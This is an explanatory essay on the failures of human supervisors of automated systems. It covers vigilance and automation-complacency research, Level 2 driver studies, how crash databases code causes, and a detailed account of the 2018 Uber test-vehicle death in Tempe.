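# When a human supervisor of automation fails: human error or oversight failure in incident records

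## What it means to supervise automation and to code a failure

Many automated systems rely on a person to watch them and step in when something goes wrong. Pilots do this for autopilots, control-room staff for power plants and, over the past decade, ordinary drivers for cars that steer themselves. Sometimes the person looks away, the machine misses a hazard and someone dies. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian after its operator had been looking down at her phone. After an accident like this, investigators, police officers and the people who maintain accident databases have to record a cause. They can name the person who stopped watching, the software that failed to brake or, less obviously, the decision to make one person's attention the last safeguard. Their choice matters because regulators and companies later count these entries to decide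 what needs fixing.

### The supervisor's task

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) defined it strictly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. The computer does this by repeatedly sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result, without waiting for a human command. Cars that steer themselves fit this definition. A broader definition also covers computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a general command into detailed actions without that feedback.

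The term comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. Supervising a machine differs in one important way, because a machine may give no sign that it has misread a scene, whereas a junior colleague who is lost can say so.

Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle of supervision has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The separation is useful for driving, where the person in the driving seat has to watch the road and the car, notice a problem, judge whether the car can handle it, and take over in time if it can't. A lapse at any of these points looks much the same from outside, because neither the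 car nor the person braked. But someone who never looked up failed differently from someone who saw the hazard and trusted the car to handle it, and different changes would have helped them.

Uber's instructions to its test operators show how much supervision can depend on diagnosis. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), operators had to monitor the road and the driving software, take control in an emergency, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and one foot over the brake, and report unusual events through a tablet. Uber also expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified an object. An operator who saw a pedestrian ahead and felt no braking therefore had to decide within a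 few seconds whether the software was late or had missed the pedestrian.

Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, so the machine should ideally supply the right information in an understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest what to do. In the nuclear plants they describe, the main safety systems trigger automatically in the most extreme cases, while people follow up and manage the milder failures. By contrast, the software in Uber's test car did the ordinary driving, and NTSB found that the primary countermeasure in an emergency was the operator.

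Another mismatch is that the textbook supervisor plans, instructs, monitors and learns from the result, whereas in a car other people have usually done most of the planning and instructing. Uber mapped the test routes, chose the weather and speeds for testing, and decided when the software could brake hard. The operator was left with the monitoring. An account of a crash that begins there will miss whatever went wrong earlier in the cycle.

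### Test operators and private drivers

Some people who supervise driving automation on public roads are paid to monitor prototypes, but far more are private drivers who bought a car with driver assistance.

Driving automation is usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, maintained by the engineering body SAE International. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, uses this scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes. A Level 2 system, or partial driving automation, can control steering and speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only on certain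 roads or in certain weather. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take back control when the system requests it, but at Level 4 nobody needs to be ready as long as the system is operating within its limits.

Under NHTSA's definition, a prototype counts as an automated driving system if its finished version is meant to be one, whether or not a safety operator is on board. A prototype's automation level therefore describes what the finished system should do, and can be a poor guide to what the person in the seat has to do now. The safety operator of a Level 4 prototype under test has nearly the same job as the driver of a Level 2 family car. Both must watch the road and be ready to act without any guaranteed warning.

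Preparation for the job varies widely. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019) some twenty months after the Tempe crash. It covers people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 systems under test, and its criteria are voluntary but fairly demanding. Candidates need three years' driving experience, a clean recent record, a drug test and a background check, and interviewers look for people who expect the machine to fail. Before supervising a test vehicle in traffic, candidates train in a classroom and on a closed course and take a written exam. The consortium recommends at least two people per vehicle in early-stage testing. It also acknowledges that as the technology improves and errors become rarer, test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer stretches.

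None of this applies to Level 2, which the consortium expressly excludes. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) likewise covers only prototypes at Levels 3 to 5. Private drivers get an owner's manual, and nobody interviews them about mindset when they buy the car. Ford's manual for cars with BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, includes the line "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times", quoted in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

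A test operator's employment gives reasons to attribute a lapse to both the operator and the employer. The operator accepted a paid duty, with training and written rules, which makes a lapse look more like a personal failing. But the employer also chose the route and the crew size and could have checked whether anyone was watching, so it had more power to prevent the lapse than anyone has to prevent a private motorist's. The motorist has no employer overseeing the driving, and the outside influences on the motorist's attention are mostly the manufacturer's design and marketing, and whatever the regulator requires of them.

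### Probable cause and contributing factors

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes long reports on a small number of US crashes. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, its specialists gather facts, piece together the sequence of events and draft a report that includes the probable cause. An office director can approve some reports under delegated authority. Others go to a public meeting, where Board members vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the staff's draft (NTSB, 2024), so the final wording is a judgement agreed on by a few people.

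The probable cause is the Board's formal statement of why the accident happened. The Board then lists contributing factors, which are conditions that helped bring the accident about. In the Tempe case, the Board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

Neither slot is a finding of fault. The current federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A separate statute keeps NTSB reports out of civil suits for damages over the same accident. Readers can still easily take a sentence about "the failure of the vehicle operator" as blame, and newspapers and databases copy the sentence without the legal disclaimer.

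The Board divides its material between probable cause and contributing factors partly by habit. The Air Current (2026), an aviation news outlet, observed that probable causes have often focused on the acts immediately before an accident, leaving institutional failures to the contributing factors. It cited as an exception the door plug that came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight in January 2024. The Board found that four bolts were missing, but it gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, along with the aviation regulator's ineffective enforcement. Since the format allows the Board to put an organisation first, putting the person at the scene first is a choice, which may or may not be right for the case.

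### What an incident code can hold

Outside aviation, the NTSB investigates only about 60 accidents a year across roads, railways, shipping and pipelines. For most other road crashes, the record is little more than entries on a form. One such entry is an incident code, a category that a coder picks from a fixed list so that people can count the event and compare it with others. If the list includes "driver inattention" and "vehicle defect" but has nothing for a badly designed monitoring task, the coder will probably pick inattention.

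NHTSA sorts reported crashes by the type of automation that was active, but even these simple categories can be misapplied. Under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The agency has been working with them on corrections. Even when the label is correct, the human supervisor has to be recorded in another field, because a prototype counts as an automated driving system with or without a safety operator. A test car with a person watching it therefore falls into the same category as a car with nobody inside.

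Fields also differ in whether the coder must choose one category or can select every category that applies. Type of automation suits a single choice, because normally one system or the other was driving. A single-choice field for the harms that make a crash reportable to NHTSA would lose information, because those harms can occur together. For example, a car that kills a pedestrian meets both the criterion for a death and the criterion for striking a vulnerable road user.

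A crash can also have more than one cause, and the format of the cause field can then change the statistics. Suppose the supervisor was looking away in all of 100 crashes, and in 60 of them the supervisor's company had never checked whether its staff were watching. If coders with a single-value field choose the last human act before impact, the database will show 100 cases of inattention and no cases of poor company supervision. With a multi-value field, it will show 100 cases of inattention and 60 of poor company supervision. The total exceeds the number of crashes, so the counts can't be charted as shares of a whole, but an analyst can find the 60 cases of poor company supervision.

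Multi-value fields also have drawbacks. Coders may differ in how many causes they select, and a regulator has little idea where to start with a crash that has nine. The NTSB's format is a sort of compromise that allows several causes but sorts them into two ranks. Anyone who copies an NTSB finding into a single-value field will most likely keep the upper rank and drop the rest.

### Four meanings of "oversight"

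The word "oversight" causes trouble in this subject, because people use it for at least four activities:

- A person watches a machine and corrects it. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, meant this when he wrote of the Tempe crash that a complacent operator "relaxes the oversight that they are supposed to provide".
- A company supervises the people who do the watching. The Board listed Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" as a contributing factor.
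- A government supervises the company. In the same list the Board included Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing, and in its Ford investigation NTSB named "insufficient federal oversight" of partial automation as a safety issue.
- In AI safety research, people or other AI models evaluate a model's behaviour during training, so that developers can reinforce what they want and correct what they don't.

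The first three meanings all occur in the NTSB's Tempe report, so a reader who searches it for "oversight failure" could blame the operator, Uber or the state of Arizona. From here on, "oversight" on its own means a person watching a machine. The other activities are called "company oversight", "government oversight" and "oversight in training".

Two questions remain. The first is what current codes leave out when a human supervisor misses a machine's failure. The second is whether investigators, courts or the public would see someone or something else as the cause of the harm if coders had a category for oversight failure. That category would record that the person assigned to monitor and correct an automated system did not do so in time, along with the conditions of that task. It could fill a gap in the records without changing where people place the blame. Codebooks and case records can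 answer much of the first question, but the second also requires evidence about how people assign blame and use the records.

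## Why people fail at monitoring automation

Psychologists have studied how people monitor machines since the 1940s, and their results bear on what a crash record should contain. An entry of "driver inattention" may be accurate, but it explains very little if almost anyone in the seat would eventually have looked away. It explains much more if most supervisors would have stayed alert.

Researchers usually describe the failure as a sequence. The events that need a response are rare, so the person gets worse at detecting them. The automation keeps working, so the person comes to trust it and does other things. The person becomes less aware of the situation and, when the automation fails, takes over late or not at all. A particular crash may involve only some of these steps, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

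### Bainbridge's argument

Most of the sequence appears in *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, written with process plants and aircraft in mind. Bainbridge began with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that are too hard to automate and gets the new job of checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it isn't.

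Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect people to have trouble monitoring automation. Even motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Manual skills fade without practice, yet the operator takes over when something unusual is going wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. A person who controls a process by hand also keeps track of its state, whereas a monitor may have to work it out during the emergency. And if the designers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can hardly check its decisions as it makes them.

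Better automation can therefore make the supervisor's task harder. As engineers remove failures, supervisors get less practice at handling them and have less reason to stay suspicious. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training that person.

The article presents an argument with little data of its own, and some of its claims apply to cars better than others. Loss of manual skill is a serious worry for a plant operator but probably a small one for a motorist who still drives by hand every day. The claims about the difficulty of monitoring a system and keeping track of its current state matter more for motorists, and experimenters have tested both.

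### Rare signals and falling vigilance

During the Second World War, British radar observers searching for submarines from aircraft missed more of the blips on their screens the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In Mackworth's Clock Test (1948), people spent two hours watching a pointer step round a blank dial about once a second. They had to respond when it made a double jump, which happened roughly a dozen times every half hour. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993). Later experimenters found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. The decline was typically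 complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People may miss more signals as a watch goes on because they become less able to detect them or less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using a person's correct detections and false alarms to estimate two quantities. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the person can tell a signal from the background, and the response criterion (β) is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. In many experiments, β rose during the watch while d′ stayed about the same. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory.

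A rising criterion can be a sensible response to rare signals. Let p be the probability that an event is a signal, and suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The best policy is then to report a signal only if the evidence is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely with a signal as without one. That ratio is 9 when one event in ten is a signal, and 999 when one in a thousand is. In a car, a collision is much worse than a needless tap on the brake, which should lower the criterion. Still, a driver who has learned that the car nearly always brakes needs a lot of evidence to conclude that this time it won't, and collecting it takes time.

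In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no vigilance decrement, although they missed many signals throughout. Performance also held steady on tasks that people had practised until they became automatic. People who start with frequent signals detect more of them later, even after signals become rare.

These findings don't establish exactly when a driver will stop paying attention. A road is more varied than the clock face Mackworth's volunteers watched, but they had about 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while a driver might wait years for one.

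### Trust in automation that keeps working

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied monitoring with automation and other tasks, both of which the Clock Test lacked. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

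After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

Researchers call the loss of detection under constant reliability "automation complacency", meaning reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked well. It differs from the vigilance decrement, in which detection declines with time spent watching, because half an hour of watching did little harm until other tasks competed for attention. Some of the routines with constant reliability performed poorly throughout, so predictability probably mattered as well as good performance. Driver assistance ought to help by removing the steering and speed control that would otherwise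 compete with monitoring, but it also leaves the driver free to pick up a phone.

### Losing track of the situation

Someone who watches passively may also understand less of what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) examined this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by measuring situation awareness, which covers how a person perceives the relevant facts, understands them and expects events to unfold. Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to choose or recommend an option. The experimenters varied how much of the decision participants made themselves, and then made the system fail.

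Where automation had lowered people's situation awareness, they took longer to make decisions after it failed. They still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. People who kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the loss was the shift from active to passive processing, since a person watching a program choose a route doesn't have to work out what a traffic report means, as they would if they were choosing the route themselves.

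The delays in this experiment can't be used to estimate braking times, because participants were choosing routes and faced no immediate hazard. But the result suggests that a supervisor can be slow to decide even after seeing everything needed for the decision.

### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that possibility on a Swedish track by putting 106 Volvo employees in the driving seat of a car that steered itself behind a lead vehicle. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

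In the first experiment, 30 people received only general instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. All of them had looked away from the path for more than two seconds at some point, and 11 had looked away for more than eight. One person was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the next two experiments, with 76 people, the car did not brake. Drivers got a warning if they looked away for too long, and 60 of them had also taken about half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects on the road. The warnings kept drivers' eyes on the path, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) found that the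 hands-on-wheel rule did not make drivers respond earlier either.

The five people who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had looked straight ahead throughout the last five seconds. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Victor and colleagues concluded that supervisors need to understand that they must act, and that watching the road with their hands on the wheel doesn't guarantee that understanding.

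The 28% is a poor guide to crash rates on public roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment with a backup driver on board, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. They also rated their trust after the event, when they could use it to explain why they had done nothing. Where the drivers looked did make some difference. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. But a cause code based on gaze alone would misdescribe several of these crashes.

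### Taking over late

Takeover studies measure how long a driver needs to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton gave 26 simulator drivers a non-urgent prompt to take over, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that people responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

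In many of these experiments, an alert prompts the driver to respond. If the automation fails without an alert, the driver has to notice the failure first. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when using automation than when driving by hand. Most manual drivers had acted before the hazard fully developed.

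Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested a silent failure after repeated use. Forty-five people drove a simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. The system worked faultlessly for 22 of them. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive and gave four seconds' notice before handing back control. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it, and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

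| | Faultless system (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the automation's limits reacted significantly faster. Nkusi and colleagues infer that the handovers kept these drivers from trusting the automation too much, which fits the older finding that early exposure to frequent signals improves later detection. The inference is plausible but not secure, because the groups took part months apart and already differed in trust before the first drive. Both groups looked away from the road for about a fifth of the time, so total time spent looking away can't explain the difference in reaction time.

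### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how rarely a lapse meets a failure. The figures below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- The system has one critical, silent failure per 50,000 miles.
- A driver uses it for 10,000 miles a year at 60 mph and looks away for 20% of that time, in glances of equal length.
- Each failure is visible for six seconds before impact, and a driver who is looking needs three seconds to respond.
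- Failures occur independently of glances.

This driver meets a critical failure on average once every five years, or about every 830 hours of monitoring. A glance of g seconds covers g/60 of a mile, so the chance that a failure begins during it is g/60 divided by 50,000.

If a failure starts while the driver is looking away, the glance does no harm as long as the driver looks back within three seconds of the start. Suppose the driver spends a share F of the time looking away, in glances that each last g seconds. The share of failures that the driver notices too late is then F × (g − 3)/g if g is more than three, and zero otherwise.

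| Glance length | Chance that a failure begins during one glance | Share of failures noticed too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 1 in 600,000 | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1 in 300,000 | 14% |

With five-second glances, the driver notices a failure too late about once in 60 years. Almost everyone who drives like this will see nothing bad happen and conclude from experience that long glances are safe. But a million such drivers would respond too late 16,000 times a year.

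Now suppose engineers make the system ten times more reliable, and drivers respond by looking away 40% of the time, in ten-second glances. They notice 28% of failures too late instead of 8%, but there are a tenth as many failures, so late responses fall from 16,000 to 5,600. Drivers have become worse supervisors, as Bainbridge argued, but the roads are safer. Inattention would also appear in a larger share of the remaining failures, which an analyst could mistake for a decline in drivers' character.

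The model is optimistic in assuming that drivers regain awareness as soon as they look back at the road. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) cites research in which looking at the road for more than six seconds was enough to restore awareness. The model also assumes that every driver who looks in time responds. If 28% of these drivers failed to act, as on the Volvo track, those who failed would outnumber the drivers with long glances away from the road by about three to one. Real drivers can lower the risk, however, by choosing to look away when the road is quiet.

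### Drivers on ordinary roads

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, analysed four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 automation was on than when it was available but off. However, drivers choose when to switch it on, and may do so on easy roads where they would have taken up secondary tasks anyway.

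Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks. A fuller 2024 report on the trial, *Rinse and repeat*, gives the share of highway driving time that each group spent on distractions such as handling a phone, eating or grooming:

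| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B supervised carefully at first and were less distracted with the automation than without it, but this later changed. The later figures come from only about an hour of driving with Pilot Assist for group A and 36 minutes for group B. Group C supplied far more data and was distracted from the start. Its members did more highway driving, had newer software, and had been trained with more emphasis on the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences, but the drivers controlled neither the software nor their training.

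Drivers also learn how much inattention a system allows. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot who drove about 12,000 miles with it over a month. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial attention reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had become quicker at doing what the reminder required, and they spent more of the time around each alert looking away or doing something else.

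Other evidence is more favourable to supervisors. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, recorded commuters in five Level 2 models for six to eight weeks and told them to drive without automation one day a week. That control day gives a fairer comparison than periods when drivers chose to switch the system off. Listening to the radio was the only secondary task that increased with automation, and drivers showed no more signs of fatigue than without it. They tended to take manual control when the road became demanding. However, system warnings grew more frequent over the weeks, so the drivers were relaxing somewhat.

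The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports similarly mixed results. A test of mental workload suggested that drivers may at first attend to the road more closely with Level 2 automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, their attention had fallen, at least on easy roads.

Some drivers supervise attentively for weeks. Their attention seems to depend on the road, their training and how long they have used the system, so a single lapse is weak evidence that a person is unusually careless.

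### The dispute over "complacency"

Researchers agree that people miss the failures of reliable automation, but they disagree about whether "complacency" explains why. Anyone who lists complacency as a cause code is assuming that it does.

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not by itself prove complacency. A supervisor with several things to watch has to sample them in turn, and even one who samples at the optimal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. They would call a supervisor complacent only for sampling less often than the optimum. On this view, to code an incident as complacency, a coder needs a record of where the supervisor looked and a calculation of how often the supervisor should have looked. Without both, the coder can record only that the supervisor missed the event.

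*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) simulates a driver who divides attention optimally between the road and a task inside the car. The simulated driver took longer in-car glances when lane centring was on and shorter ones at higher speeds, and data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles showed the same patterns. Longer glances under automation are therefore compatible with a rational division of attention. But the optimum depends on whose risk is counted. A driver who weighs a text message sensibly against their own risk may still look up too rarely to keep pedestrians safe. Even an optimum that included the risk to pedestrians would be less strict than owner's manuals that require constant attention.

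In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, a familiar label that stands in for an explanation. An investigator attributes a missed failure to complacency, then cites the missed failure as evidence of complacency. Because the label doesn't break down into anything measurable, no observation could show it to be wrong. A codebook based on their argument would drop the category and record specific details, such as where the operator was looking and what the display showed.

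In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that such concepts can be measured separately from performance, are supported by a large body of experiments, and help in choosing between remedies. An experimenter can vary a system's reliability and predict who will monitor it less, and the results can disprove the prediction. Their position would allow a coder to record complacency in an incident if there was evidence for it besides the accident.

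The reply works well for the laboratory, where experimenters set the automation's reliability beforehand and can track people's eyes. It helps less with a crash file that contains an outcome, a short statement from the driver and perhaps no video. The coder would usually have to infer complacency from the crash itself, which is the circularity Dekker and Hollnagel complained about. All three camps would accept an entry such as "eyes off the road for five seconds, after 40 minutes without a fault", and someone with enough data could then judge whether the driver was complacent.

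## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe

Uber's car recorded what its software detected and planned before the Tempe crash, and a camera filmed the operator's face. With this evidence, which was far more than a driver's statement would have provided, the NTSB could time both the software's failure and the operator's to within about a second.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 mph. Uber's software had been driving it for 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, on her second loop of an 11-mile test route that evening.

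### The last six seconds

The table follows the timeline in the NTSB report, which gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds. The other distances are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 380 feet | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | 350 feet | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
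| 5.2 | 325 feet | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 260 feet | The software classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary |
| 3.9 | 243 feet | The software predicts that this "vehicle" will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 235 to 170 feet | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
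| 2.6 | 160 feet | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 90 feet | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 73 feet | The software predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | 60 feet | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 12 feet | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
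| 0.02 | 1 foot | Vasquez starts to steer, which switches the automation off |
| 0 | 0 feet | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It classified each object and assigned it a likely goal based on its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the class changed. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, so the software lost the few seconds of positions that would have shown her moving steadily sideways. If it had classified her correctly and consistently, it might have been able to predict her path from her speed. Even then, Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from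 a crosswalk.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 0.71 g, or a very rapid build-up of braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the software braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

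Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. The car had 73 feet left when the software recognised the emergency, so immediate full braking would in theory have stopped it just in time. At the software's limit of 0.71 g, the car needed about 88 feet. Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

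Vasquez began steering about a second after she looked up, a fairly quick reaction. Even if she had braked fully the moment she looked up, the car would not quite have stopped in time.

### Uber's supervisory arrangement

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat alongside with a laptop and logged anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted a tablet that made logging simpler, and it told NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified logging but found that a lone operator still had more to do than before, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a second person who could watch the road and whose presence might have discouraged phone use.

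Inadequate training is a poor explanation for the crash. Vasquez completed a three-week programme of classroom lessons, closed-course driving, tests and a week with a mentor. On the closed course, trainees practised watching for jaywalkers, represented by motorised dummies. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Uber had prepared its operators for a hazard that its software was not designed to account for. However, Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* examined Uber's training materials after the crash and found them somewhat unclear about when operators should take control.

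Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. The rule was in a general policy booklet, and operators did not sign the rule separately. Uber could have enforced it with the camera facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

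Footage from the night of the crash shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened one loop later. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

That 34% is close to the figure for the most distracted group in the Volvo Pilot Assist trial, although that trial also counted activities such as eating, which a driver can do while watching the road. Even so, Vasquez's inattention may have been less unusual than it looked to people who saw only video of the last few seconds before the crash. Footage of the other operators would allow a better comparison, but the NTSB report doesn't provide one. The 18 violations can't replace that comparison, because Uber rarely looked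 for violations.

According to *Death By Uber 1*, by the human-factors specialist Marc Green, some Uber staff worried that working alone would make operators bored and easily distracted, and suggested random checks of the video. Green also cites a 2022 *Wired* article by Lauren Smiley, which reported that an Uber supervisor asked for the second person back a few days before the crash, after cars with one occupant kept returning damaged.

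### Volvo's disabled braking system

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers set these systems to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

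Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing over 20 runs. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. In 17 runs the car missed Herzberg even if the driver did not respond, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo's result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed that night. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

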